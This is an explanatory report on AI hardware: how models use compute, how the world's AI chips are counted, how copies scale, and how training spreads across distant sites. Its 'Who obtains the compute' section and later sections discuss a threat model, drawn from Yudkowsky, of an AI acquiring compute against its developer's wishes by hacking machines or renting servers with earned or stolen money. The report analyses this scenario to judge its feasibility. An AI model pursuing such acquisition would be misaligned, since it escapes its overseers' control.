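# Hardware limits on AI systems: how fast could a system acquire more compute?

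## What does an AI system run on, and in what ways can it scale?

Artificial intelligence systems run on specialised computer chips, most of them in large data centres that supply electricity, cooling and network links. Compute is the computing power that a system uses. The amount available limits how many people a system can serve, how long it can work on one problem and how capable a successor its developer can train. Forecasts of very rapid AI progress therefore depend partly on how fast a system, or the company behind it, could get more compute. Some writers have imagined an AI spreading across thousands of times more hardware within minutes. Others expect chips, money and construction times to limit the pace.

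### Weights and memory

An AI model is mostly numbers, called weights or parameters, plus a comparatively short program that combines them with an input. Training sets the weights. When a language model runs, the chips combine the text so far with the weights to produce the next token (a word or a piece of one), then go through the weights again for the token after that. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed for video games.

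Each token requires another pass through the weights, so the weights have to be kept in the fast memory attached to the chips. The H100, a GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2022, has 80 gigabytes (GB) of this memory and can read it at roughly 3,000 GB per second. A good solid-state drive delivers perhaps 10 GB per second, so reading the weights from a drive for each token would make the system hundreds of times slower.

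A model needs at least enough chips to hold its weights in memory. If a model has 1 trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, its weights fill 1,000 GB. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the model needs at least thirteen of them to run. H100s usually come eight to a server, so in practice an operator would use two servers. The remaining 280 GB would hold the intermediate results that the chips must keep for each conversation in progress. Using chips with more memory or storing each weight in fewer bits reduces the number of chips needed.

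A trillion parameters is a realistic size. NVIDIA's *Kimi K2.6 NVFP4* (2026), the data sheet for a compressed version of a Chinese model, lists 1 trillion parameters, with 32 billion active for any one token. This "sparse" design greatly reduces arithmetic but not memory, because the next token may use different weights. The newer Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Each query activates only a fraction of them, but the operator must store them all, as Tom's Hardware's *Kimi K3 rocks the AI industry* points out. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of thirty-five H100s.

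### Counting computation

The basic unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. According to a 2024 analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, an H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers. Epoch also estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and that training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 4 × 10^25, on 16,000 H100s over 72 days.

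Those Llama figures also show how far real use falls short of a chip's rated speed. Running flat out for 72 days, 16,000 H100s would have performed about 10^26 operations, so Meta got roughly 40% of the theoretical maximum. Engineers call this fraction utilisation, and it enters the formula that converts a training run into hardware:

$$\text{chip-hours} = \frac{\text{total FLOP}}{\text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600}$$

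Multiplying the result by an hourly rent gives a cost. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) used this method to estimate costs for two Chinese developers. They assumed a utilisation of only 15 to 35% for the main stage of training, and even lower utilisation for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.

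Data centres contain many types of chip, so analysts add up their capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates this figure by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI chose the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024.

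The H100e is based on chips' published specifications and leaves out memory and the links between chips. The H800, a variant of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, counts as one H100e because it has the same peak speed, although Denain and Wu allowed for lower utilisation because data moves through it more slowly. An H100e total is a decent guide to how much arithmetic a fleet of chips can do, but a weaker guide to how many large models it can hold.

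### What developers use compute for

Training compute produces a model. Inference compute runs an existing model, whether for customers or for the developer's own staff. Experimental compute tests ideas before a developer commits to a final training run. Final runs can take a small share of a company's research and development compute. Denain and Wu estimated that they accounted for 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on such compute in 2024. The figures for the Chinese firms MiniMax and Z.ai were 22.6% and 12.3%. Most of the remainder went on trials at various scales, generating artificial training data, and models that the companies never released.

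These figures are shares of spending. Final runs probably make up a somewhat larger share of the operations performed, because experiments leave chips idle more often. The figures also cover only three companies and have wide error bars. Still, the FLOP figure for a finished model clearly leaves out most of what its developer spent to develop it. Final-run compute and total compute can even move in opposite directions. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, GPT-5 needed a smaller final run than GPT-4.5 but probably more compute in total, once experiments are counted.

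Inference takes much of the rest of a developer's budget. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI also used press reports to derive Anthropic's spending that year, about $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference. Much of the same hardware can do all three jobs, so a developer can move chips from serving customers to research and back. R&D and inference also overlap, because reinforcement learning consists largely of running the model and grading its outputs.

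### What counts as a copy

Forecasts often give the size of a future AI workforce as a number of copies. *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, describes "hundreds of millions of AGIs" automating AI research, where an AGI (artificial general intelligence) is a system that can do most of the mental work people do. Such a number means little unless the reader knows what the forecaster counted as a copy.

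A copy of a model might be only a file on a disk, which does no work. Anyone who has the model's weights can make more of these files for very little money. An instance is a copy that an operator has loaded onto a set of chips, such as the sixteen H100s above, and it can work on many tasks at once.

An H100 chip can do arithmetic much faster than it can read a model's weights from memory. Reading 80 GB of weights takes about 25 milliseconds, in which time the chip could perform some 50 trillion 8-bit operations. Applying those 80 billion weights to one token takes only 160 billion operations, a multiplication and an addition for each weight. A chip serving one conversation at a time would therefore use about a third of one percent of its arithmetic capacity and spend nearly all its time waiting for memory. So operators process the next token of many conversations together in a batch, reading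 the weights once for all of them. By this estimate, around 300 simultaneous conversations would keep the chip fully busy. The practical number is often lower because each conversation also takes up memory, while sparse models need larger batches.

OpenAI has to share each running instance of a model among many users. Epoch AI estimates that the company used about 1.7 million H100 equivalents (H100e) at the end of 2025 and served around a billion people. If half of that capacity went to inference, there were more than a thousand users for every H100e. Giving each user a private sixteen-chip instance would have taken 16 billion chips.

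Forecasts of how many AI workers a cluster can run can differ by orders of magnitude depending on what counts as a worker. A cluster of 16,000 H100s can run 1,000 instances of a trillion-parameter model if each instance uses sixteen chips. If each instance handles 200 tasks at a time and each task counts as a worker, the same cluster runs 200,000 workers. Adjusting for how much faster than a person each one writes raises the count further.

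### Four ways to scale

The most direct way for a system to grow is to run more copies, which takes inference compute. Once chips are available, an operator only has to load the weights onto them. Each new copy is as capable as the existing ones, so adding copies increases the amount of work the system can do in parallel.

A system can also use more computation on each task, by reasoning at greater length before it answers or by making many attempts and keeping the best. This takes inference compute too, so it leaves less for running more copies. On a fixed set of chips, a system that produces ten times as many tokens per task can complete only about a tenth as many tasks.

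Training a larger successor, or training one for longer, takes compute for the training run and usually a good deal of compute for experiments beforehand. It is also a slower way to scale. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the time to train a new leading model at about three months. A larger successor also needs more memory per instance, so the same chips hold fewer instances.

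Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist who has long argued that AI could improve very suddenly, sharply distinguished a larger mind from a larger number of minds. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), he wrote that four chimpanzees do not add up to one human, and that a thousand scientists who talk to each other are not the same as one who has read and connected all their papers. The comparison with brains is loose, but it is a reason not to treat doubling the number of copies of a model as equivalent to doubling its size.

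Better software is the remaining way to scale, and the only one that can raise output on the same chips. Forethought includes in this category better training algorithms, improvements made to a model after its main training, artificial training data and better ways of using compute while the model runs. All of these raise algorithmic efficiency, which means the system needs less compute to reach a given level of capability. Researchers multiply physical compute by this efficiency to get effective compute, so a developer whose methods become twice as efficient doubles its effective compute without buying any hardware. Finding these improvements still takes compute for experiments, and many of them take effect only after a new training run. Some theorists expect AI systems to take over this research and speed it up with no new hardware, a scenario known as a software intelligence explosion.

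### Who obtains the compute

In one case, a developer scales its own system. Managers decide how many chips to use, the company signs the contracts and pays, and suppliers know whom they are dealing with. This remains true even if the AI writes the code or recommends the purchase. Katja Grace described this case in *Superintelligence 6* (2014), her notes on a chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. She wrote that a project might grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more hardware.

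In the other case, the AI system obtains compute for itself, without its developer deciding that it should and perhaps against the developer's wishes. It must either buy the compute, which takes money (its own or someone else's) and a supplier willing to deal with it, or break into computers. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay describes both versions. His imagined AI starts on a cluster of a thousand processors and improves so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended machines on the internet, or rents computers and uses half of them to provide a service in nearly unlimited demand, which pays for them all. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) describes an AI that buys or steals access to vastly more hardware without needing to build chip factories first.

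The idea of renting came from cloud computing, then new, in which a provider owns data centres and rents out their machines over the internet. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), written for the US standards agency, lists among the essential features of cloud computing that customers can obtain capacity without dealing with any human at the provider, and that this capacity will "often appear to be unlimited". Price did not seem to limit speed either. According to *Above the Clouds* (2009), a report by computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, a thousand cloud servers for one hour cost no more than one in-house server for a thousand hours. For an AI on a modest cluster, the hardware limit therefore appeared to be its ability to pay.

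The appearance depends on the customer being small relative to the provider's stock of idle machines. In the discussion below Grace's notes, a reader raised the related objection that if hardware is cheap and helpful, it would be surprising for a project to reach human-level AI without already using a lot of it. Another reader answered that an AI might earn or steal the money for more, but thought this would matter only for a handful of people in a basement, not for a government-sized project.

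Leading developers now resemble the government-sized project. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware, as the early writers foresaw, but at a scale of a million H100e or more. Yudkowsky contrasted the slow growth of the human brain with an AI that expands onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. An AI that started with a thousand processors would need five million. One that started with OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 would need almost 9 billion H100e, far more than all the AI chips in existence.

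## What does more hardware buy, and does it have to be in one place?

An AI system's capability does not rise in proportion to its hardware. The size of the gain and how close together the chips have to be both depend on whether the operator trains a better model or runs more copies of the existing one.

### Returns to training compute

Measuring the gain from a larger training run requires a common scale of capability. Epoch AI publishes one, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines models' scores on many benchmarks into a single number. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, compared models' ECI scores with the compute that developers had used to train them. They found a slope of about 6.5 points per unit of the natural logarithm of compute:

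$$\text{gain in ECI} \approx 6.5 \times \ln\left(\frac{\text{new training compute}}{\text{old training compute}}\right)$$

The natural logarithm of 2 is about 0.69, so doubling training compute gives about 4.5 points. The logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, so ten times the compute gives about 15.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.7, and 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. One point corresponds to about 17% more compute. A tenfold increase in compute therefore raises the score by almost as much as the gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.8, although Anthropic probably achieved that gain partly through better methods.

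Because the relation is logarithmic, each equal gain takes more chips than the last. A developer that trains on a million chips gains 4.5 points by adding another million, and then needs two million more for the next 4.5. An AI that started on a thousand chips and reached a million could train a successor about 45 points better, while a developer that already had a million would need a billion for the same improvement.

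The relation has stayed close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale over many orders of magnitude. But the slope comes from comparing existing models, and larger models have usually also been newer ones with better algorithms, so the slope may include some gains that didn't come from compute. Data on training compute are also scarce for models released since 2024. Cunningham and colleagues use the slope to test whether AI progress could sustain its own acceleration, but it also gives a rough estimate of how much capability more hardware adds. They cite growth in training compute of four to five times a year since 2010. At that rate, the slope implies a gain of 9 or 10 points a year from compute alone.

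### Training a better model or running the old one for longer

Using more inference compute on a task can often substitute for using a better model. Training is a large one-time expense that improves performance on every later task, whereas the operator has to pay for extra inference on each task.

Cunningham and colleagues express the trade in a simple formula. If *K* is the amount of inference compute and *C* is capability, defined as *e* raised to the power of the ECI score, then

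$$\text{effective AI labour} = C^{\gamma} \times K$$

A γ of 0.15 to 0.3, derived from a 2023 study by Villalobos and Atkinson of Epoch AI, makes one extra ECI point equivalent to 16 to 35% more inference compute. Doubling training compute adds 4.5 points, which is equivalent to using about two to four times as much inference compute.

These numbers also imply how a developer should divide compute between training and inference to use the least total compute for a fixed amount of work. Each 1% of extra training compute lets the developer cut inference compute by 1 to 2%, so the total is lowest when training gets one to two times as much compute as inference. In 2024, Epoch AI used a simpler argument to reach a similar conclusion, that developers should give the two comparable amounts.

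The value of γ is uncertain because, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, it combines two outdated estimates that involved different tasks and different generations of models. The formula also assumes that enough inference compute can make up for any gap in capability. It implies that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could match Opus 4.8 with 11 to 120 times the inference compute. That may hold for tasks the older model sometimes gets right, but no multiple would be enough for tasks it can't do at all, which was the point of Yudkowsky's comparison with chimpanzees.

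### Why parallel copies duplicate work

When copies of a model work on unrelated tasks, such as answering different customers, twice as many copies do twice as much work. Doubling the copies helps less when they all work on the same problem. Copies with the same weights have the same knowledge and habits, so they tend to try the same ideas first and make the same mistakes.

Even copies that work independently bring diminishing returns. If one attempt at a problem has a 10% chance of success, ten independent attempts give a 65% chance that at least one succeeds, and fifty give more than 99%, so the next fifty add almost nothing. Real attempts by one model are less independent. If all the copies fail because they lack the same knowledge, a thousand attempts are no better than one. Someone also has to recognise the successful attempt, which is easy for a program with good tests and hard for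 a business plan.

Some work also has to happen in order. If a tenth of a project consists of steps that each depend on the one before, running more copies can't make the project more than ten times faster. More copies also can't shorten an experiment that takes a week to run.

Economists allow for such losses in their models of research. In a standard model, which Cunningham and colleagues start from, the rate of discovery rises with the number of researchers raised to a power λ. If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the rate. If λ is 0.5, doubling the researchers raises the rate by only 41%, and doubling the rate takes four times as many researchers. Cunningham and colleagues do not fix a value for λ. Copies of one model might duplicate each other's work more than human researchers do, because they are so alike. They might also duplicate less, because an operator can assign each copy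 a different approach and have them share every result.

### Work that can run on scattered machines

Instances of a model that work on separate tasks need little network bandwidth. To start a trillion-parameter model on a rented server, an operator has to send the server about 1,000 GB of weights, which takes a little over two hours at 1 gigabit per second (Gbit/s). After that, the network only has to carry the text of the tasks and answers, which is a few kilobytes per page. A thousand instances can therefore do about as much work on separate tasks in a thousand buildings as in one.

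A single instance is harder to spread out, because its chips have to exchange intermediate results for every token. *Petals*, a volunteer project from BigScience, runs a large model across home computers that each hold some of the model's layers. It generates up to 6 tokens per second with Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. A single H100 could produce about 40, judging by the speed of its memory. Whole servers, with eight or more GPUs each, would therefore be more useful than single chips to a system spreading across rented hardware.

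Some training work can also be spread across many locations. In reinforcement learning, many machines can generate attempts at tasks while a smaller group grades them and updates the weights. The machines generating attempts can use a model that is a few updates old, so they don't have to wait for each new version. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the company Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model called INTELLECT-2 this way, with attempts from more than 800 nodes, each a machine or group of machines that works as one unit. The machines generating attempts used four times as much compute as those doing the training.

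### Why one large training run needs fast links

The main stage of training is more demanding. Developers usually divide it between sites by giving each site a full copy of the model and a different share of the data. Each site uses its share to compute a gradient, a list with one proposed adjustment per weight. The sites then combine their gradients, update all the copies identically and go on to the next batch of data.

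The amount of data each site has to send depends on the model's size. If a model has 100 billion weights and the update to each weight takes two bytes, one set of updates is 200 GB, or 1,600 gigabits. Sending it takes 4 seconds over a 400 Gbit/s data-centre link and about 27 minutes over a 1 Gbit/s internet connection.

A training run repeats this exchange many times. Epoch AI calculates that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, needed about 235,000 updates. That many exchanges of 200 GB would take 11 days at 4 seconds each, or 12 years at 1,600 seconds each, not counting computation. For DeepSeek-V3 itself, Epoch AI puts the time at 5,000 years over a typical home connection with an upload speed of 0.06 Gbit/s.

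Bandwidth, the amount of data a link carries per second, is the main obstacle to training across distant sites. Latency, the delay before a signal arrives, matters much less. Light travels through optical fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so each thousand kilometres adds 5 milliseconds. Epoch AI considered an 11,000 km loop around the United States, where each exchange would take at least 110 milliseconds. That delay would still allow 240 million updates in 300 days, about a thousand times as many as DeepSeek-V3 needed.

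A developer that can pay for its own fibre can train a model across distant sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* works through a hypothetical run that draws 10 gigawatts spread across 23 sites, for developers who cannot get that much electricity in one place. The sites would lie along 4,800 km of fibre in the eastern United States and train a model with 72 trillion parameters. Each batch would take just under 5 seconds to process. With links of 6 million Gbit/s, thirty times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable, the sites could exchange gradients in about 0.22 seconds, so the whole run would take at most 5% longer than on a single site. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

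Google has already split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby data centre buildings, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart. Splitting training would be harder for an AI system that rented servers from several providers, because it would have to use whatever connections those servers already had.

### Training methods that send less data

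Researchers have found several ways to train over slow connections. DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, reduces the number of exchanges by having each node train alone for many steps before the nodes share the total change in their weights. In tests, nodes trained for up to 500 steps between exchanges with a small loss in quality. In the example above, this would cut the number of exchanges from 235,000 to 470, and the time they take at 1 Gbit/s from 12 years to 9 days.

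Nodes can also send less data each time. They can round each number to 4 bits or fewer instead of the usual 32, or send only the largest changes and save the rest for a later round. Another technique is to send the model in pieces while the chips keep computing, so they spend less time waiting for transfers.

These methods make training less efficient, especially as the number of nodes grows. Epoch AI estimates that going from one node to eight with DiLoCo is equivalent to cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. Extending that trend to 10,000 nodes gives a factor of 6, so 10,000 nodes would achieve about as much as 1,700 nodes' worth of chips in a single cluster. At 6.5 ECI points per unit of log compute, this lowers capability by under 3 points with eight nodes and about 12 with 10,000. The larger figure is a long extrapolation, since nobody has trained a model on close to 10,000 nodes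 this way.

Another weakness of spread-out training is that every node has to wait for the slowest. A newer version of DiLoCo, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), deals with this by letting groups of chips at Google train at their own pace and send updates to a central program, which combines whatever has arrived. In tests with models of up to 9 billion parameters, it matched the results of ordinary training while using about a hundredth of the bandwidth.

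With the same method, a developer could add newly obtained chips to a run already in progress, even if the chips were far away or of a different generation. Douillard and colleagues trained a model on four groups of chips and, for half of the computation, increased this to sixteen groups by using spare capacity at distant sites. The run took 62% of the time it would have taken without the extra chips; the best possible was 50%. Ordinary training with the same extra chips took 80%, and with fewer extra chips it was slower than with none. The test model had only 2 billion parameters, however, and the chips all belonged to one company.

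### The largest models trained over the internet

Covenant-72B, from March 2026, appears to be the largest model fully trained over ordinary internet connections. Up to twenty participants at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, trained its 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). Anyone with suitable hardware could join or leave during the run, and at least seventy participants took part. They compressed their updates by a factor of 146. After every 20 minutes of computation, they needed only 70 seconds to synchronise, at download speeds of no more than 0.5 Gbit/s. The chips were therefore computing 94.5% of the time, compared with 82% for INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that Prime Intellect trained over the internet in 2024.

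The 94.5% figure reflects only time lost to communication, not how much less the model learned from each token than it would have in a single cluster. Covenant-72B did about as well on benchmarks as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained conventionally on nearly twice as many tokens. Llama 2 dates from 2023, though, and differences in training data make the comparison rough. *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes Covenant-72B as a model that people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024.

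Each participant in that run had to hold the entire model. Other projects divide the model, so that each machine stores a few layers and passes its intermediate results to the next. *Agora* (2026) reports on an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz describes a much larger test by the company Macrocosmos, with 100 billion parameters spread over 48 older A100 GPUs in five American data centres. By compressing the intermediate results 64-fold, Macrocosmos reached about 65% of the speed of chips in one place. It stopped the run after two days and 1.1 billion tokens because of the cost. At the system's speed of 9,000 tokens per second, a trillion tokens would have taken more than three years. The company 0G advertises a distributed run with 107 billion parameters, but presents it as a demonstration of its training framework and contrasts it with Covenant's finished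 model.

These projects can be compared with a conventional run that the open research project Marin began in August 2026. The model has 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active for each token. Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026) describes a plan to train it on 18 trillion tokens in about three months. The hardware is eleven Nvidia racks with 72 GPUs each, according to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026).

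| Training run | Parameters | Tokens | Hardware | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | up to 112 H100s | 6 × 10^22 |
| Covenant-72B, internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | typically up to 160 B200s | about 5 × 10^23 |
| Orion-100B, internet, stopped early | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 48 A100s | about 7 × 10^20 |
| Marin 535B-A23B, conventional, planned | 535 billion | 18 trillion | 792 GPUs in GB200 racks | about 2.7 × 10^24 |
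| Grok 4, conventional | not public | not public | not public | about 5 × 10^26 |

The figures for Covenant-72B and Orion-100B come from the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Marin, which is small next to the leading companies, planned to use more than five times as much compute as Covenant-72B. Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, used about a thousand times as much as Covenant-72B. On the ECI slope, a thousandfold increase in compute corresponds to 45 points, almost three times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. The largest runs have probably grown since Grok 4.

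Epoch AI does not expect bandwidth to limit the size of internet training runs. It thinks existing methods could be combined to train much larger models, and found that the compute used in the largest internet runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for leading models. The harder problem is gathering enough chips. The largest volunteer computing project so far, Folding@home, simulated proteins on home computers and reached 2.4 × 10^18 operations per second at its peak. An AI system with a scattered network of that size could run many copies of itself as soon as it had sent out the weights. To train a successor with about 2 × 10^25 operations, roughly what OpenAI used for GPT-4, it would need 100 days at Folding@home's peak speed.

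## How much AI compute exists, and how many copies of a system could it run?

Nobody keeps an official count of the world's AI chips, so researchers estimate the total from what chip companies and their suppliers report. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put it at more than 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e). At full power, these chips would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's average consumption. Servers, networks and cooling roughly double the power needed.

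### How researchers estimate the stock

Epoch AI estimates the sales of Nvidia, which accounts for over 60% of the total, mainly from the company's reported revenue and reported chip prices. For example, it estimates that Nvidia sold about 550,000 H100s and H200s in the first quarter of 2024 at around $25,000 each, for a total of $13.8 billion. The 90% range is 467,000 to 647,000 chips.

Other companies are harder to track. Google had its TPUs made for its own use, so Epoch AI bases its estimate on the accounts of Broadcom, which supplies them. Epoch is least sure about Amazon, where known data centres set a minimum but the central estimate depends on indirect evidence. In most of the ranges, the high end is about twice the low end. The count leaves out smaller chip designers and does not subtract retired chips. Neither omission matters much, because sales have grown so fast that most of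 the stock was sold in the last two years.

Chips may not be running yet when they are counted as sold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100e. About 16 million of those were running at that point if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six.

About 12 million H100e had been sold by mid-2025, and Epoch AI's growth figures imply 2.6 times as many a year later, or 31 million. Another quarter of sales at the recent pace brings the total to about 40 million by the end of September 2026. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026), a trade press article, reports that the sixty or so largest sites had about 12 million H100e in July, or 27% of deployed compute. That implies a higher world total of 44 million, but some of those sites were still under construction, so the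 percentage is hard to interpret. The calculations below use 40 million.

### Why the growth figures differ

Epoch AI has published several growth rates for AI compute, which cover different periods and measure different things.

| What is growing | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute of the chips sold each quarter | since 2022 | 3.3 times | 7 months |
| Compute of the chips sold each quarter | since 2024 | 2.5 times | 9 months |
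| Compute of all chips sold to date | year to mid-2026 | 2.6 times | 9 months |
| Capacity of all those chips to run agents | year to mid-2026 | 4.6 times | 5 to 6 months |

The first two rates differ because of 2023, when quarterly sales of compute grew at a rate of about sixfold per year after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI's estimate of a doubling every 7 months includes that surge, while the October 2026 estimate starts in 2024. Epoch AI also sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. They may only reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by July.

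The 4.6-fold figure in Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* is for agents, which are models that work through long tasks by themselves. The H100e leaves out memory and the links between chips, so Epoch AI built an index that includes them (Li 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). Newer chips have improved more in memory and links than in arithmetic. The average H100e could run almost 1.8 times as many agents in mid-2026 as a year earlier (4.6 divided by 2.6). Epoch AI expects this growth to slow.

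The 4.6-fold rate is the relevant one for estimating how many copies the world's chips could run, but the 2.5- or 2.6-fold rate is a better guide to the size of the next training run.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. Google was the largest single owner at the end of 2025, with about a quarter of the world total, and Meta owned another 10%.

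OpenAI and Anthropic rent their chips from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. At Google and Meta, the AI labs have to share chips with other parts of the business, such as the systems that choose which ads and posts people see. About half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud division, which rents much of it to outside customers.

| Developer | Compute used at the end of 2025 (H100e) |
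|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million |
| Anthropic | over 1 million |
| xAI | 0.6 to 0.7 million |
| Google DeepMind | slightly under half of Google's 4 million |
| Meta's AI laboratory | perhaps half of Meta's 2.3 million |

Together these total about 6.5 million H100e, or 40% of the 16 million running at the time. Epoch AI says only that the five probably used less than half. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are little more than guesses about how each company divides its chips. The OpenAI estimate is much firmer. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts to 1.74 million H100e. A separate calculation from the $16.3 billion OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing gives 1.64 million.

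The rest of the world's compute runs smaller companies' language models, open models that anyone can download, recommendation systems, image and video generators, and scientific work.

The leading developers' share will probably rise. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year up to the end of 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. In an illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and keep growing fourfold a year while the world's stock triples. Their share would grow by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years and reaching 80% within five. They also have the money to keep buying. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and its spending has been growing fourfold a year.

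Dylan Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expects the change sooner. He thinks the two companies will control most of the world's usable AI compute by 2028, according to 华尔街见闻's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*. He expects them to be taking half of all new capacity by the end of 2027, with chips that do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation.

Once a few developers use most of the chips, they can no longer grow faster than the industry. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold growth would then require the whole industry to more than double its spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

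### How many copies the chips could run

To estimate how many human-level systems could run when the first one appears, *Counting AGIs* divides the available compute by the compute each copy needs. The same method works for current models. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per weight needs sixteen H100s, so 40 million H100e could run 2.5 million instances.

This division uses an H100's memory for each H100e, which is roughly right for newer chips too. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200s counts as about 180 H100e and has 13,400 GB of memory, or 74 GB per H100e, compared with 80 GB for an H100.

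Each instance can handle fewer tasks when each task involves more text, because the chips must store intermediate results for all of the text. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates that Kimi K2.6 needs about 0.28 GB of memory for every 8,000 tokens. An instance on sixteen H100s has 280 GB left after loading the weights, which is enough for 1,000 conversations of 8,000 tokens, but only about 60 of 128,000 tokens. An agent that reads large documents or a whole program is closer to the 128,000-token case. The table assumes 200 tasks per instance, which leaves room for 40,000 tokens each.

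| Share of the world's stock | H100e | Instances | Tasks at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 40 million | 2.5 million | 500 million |
| 10% | 4 million | 250,000 | 50 million |
| 1% | 400,000 | 25,000 | 5 million |
| 0.1% | 40,000 | 2,500 | 500,000 |

No one could divert the whole stock to a single system. The 10% row is close to OpenAI's share at the end of 2025, so it represents a leading developer that stopped all its research and ran only copies of one model. The 1% row is comparable to the compute that Anthropic agreed to rent from xAI in 2026 for up to $15 billion a year, which covers the entire Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. Anthropic also signed much larger contracts with Amazon and Google that year, for several gigawatts that will come online over several years. An AI system that had to find its own hardware would probably start far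 below the 0.1% row.

Epoch AI's estimates of how fast chips produce text provide a check on the figure of 500 million. Epoch AI modelled Kimi K2.6 running on every GB200 and GB300 that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the compute then in existence. These chips could produce 20 billion tokens per second when each request contained 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million tokens per second when each contained 128,000. At 35 tokens per second per task, the slowest speed that Epoch AI thought users would accept, the chips could run between 14 million and 570 million tasks at once. The total stock of compute in September 2026 is about five times as large as this group of chips, so it could run between 70 million and 2.9 billion.

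The most capable models probably need more hardware per task than Kimi K2.6. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the chips manufacturers can produce from 2025 to 2027, given the supply of fast memory, could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's best models, or about 1.9 billion on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model. An agent can work all 168 hours of the week, about four times as long as a full-time employee, so the agents on the best models would supply as many working hours as 140 million to 700 million people. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

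These comparisons cover only hours, not how fast an agent works, how good its work is or how much of it duplicates the work of other copies.

### The hardware overhang argument

Several writers thought that when the first human-level AI was built, there would already be enough hardware to run a huge number of copies, a situation known as a hardware overhang. They pointed out that computers get cheaper every year whether or not anyone knows how to build such an AI. If the missing piece is software, and researchers take a long time to find it, a single copy will need only a tiny part of the world's hardware by the time they succeed. Copying software takes little time, so one system could become millions almost at once.

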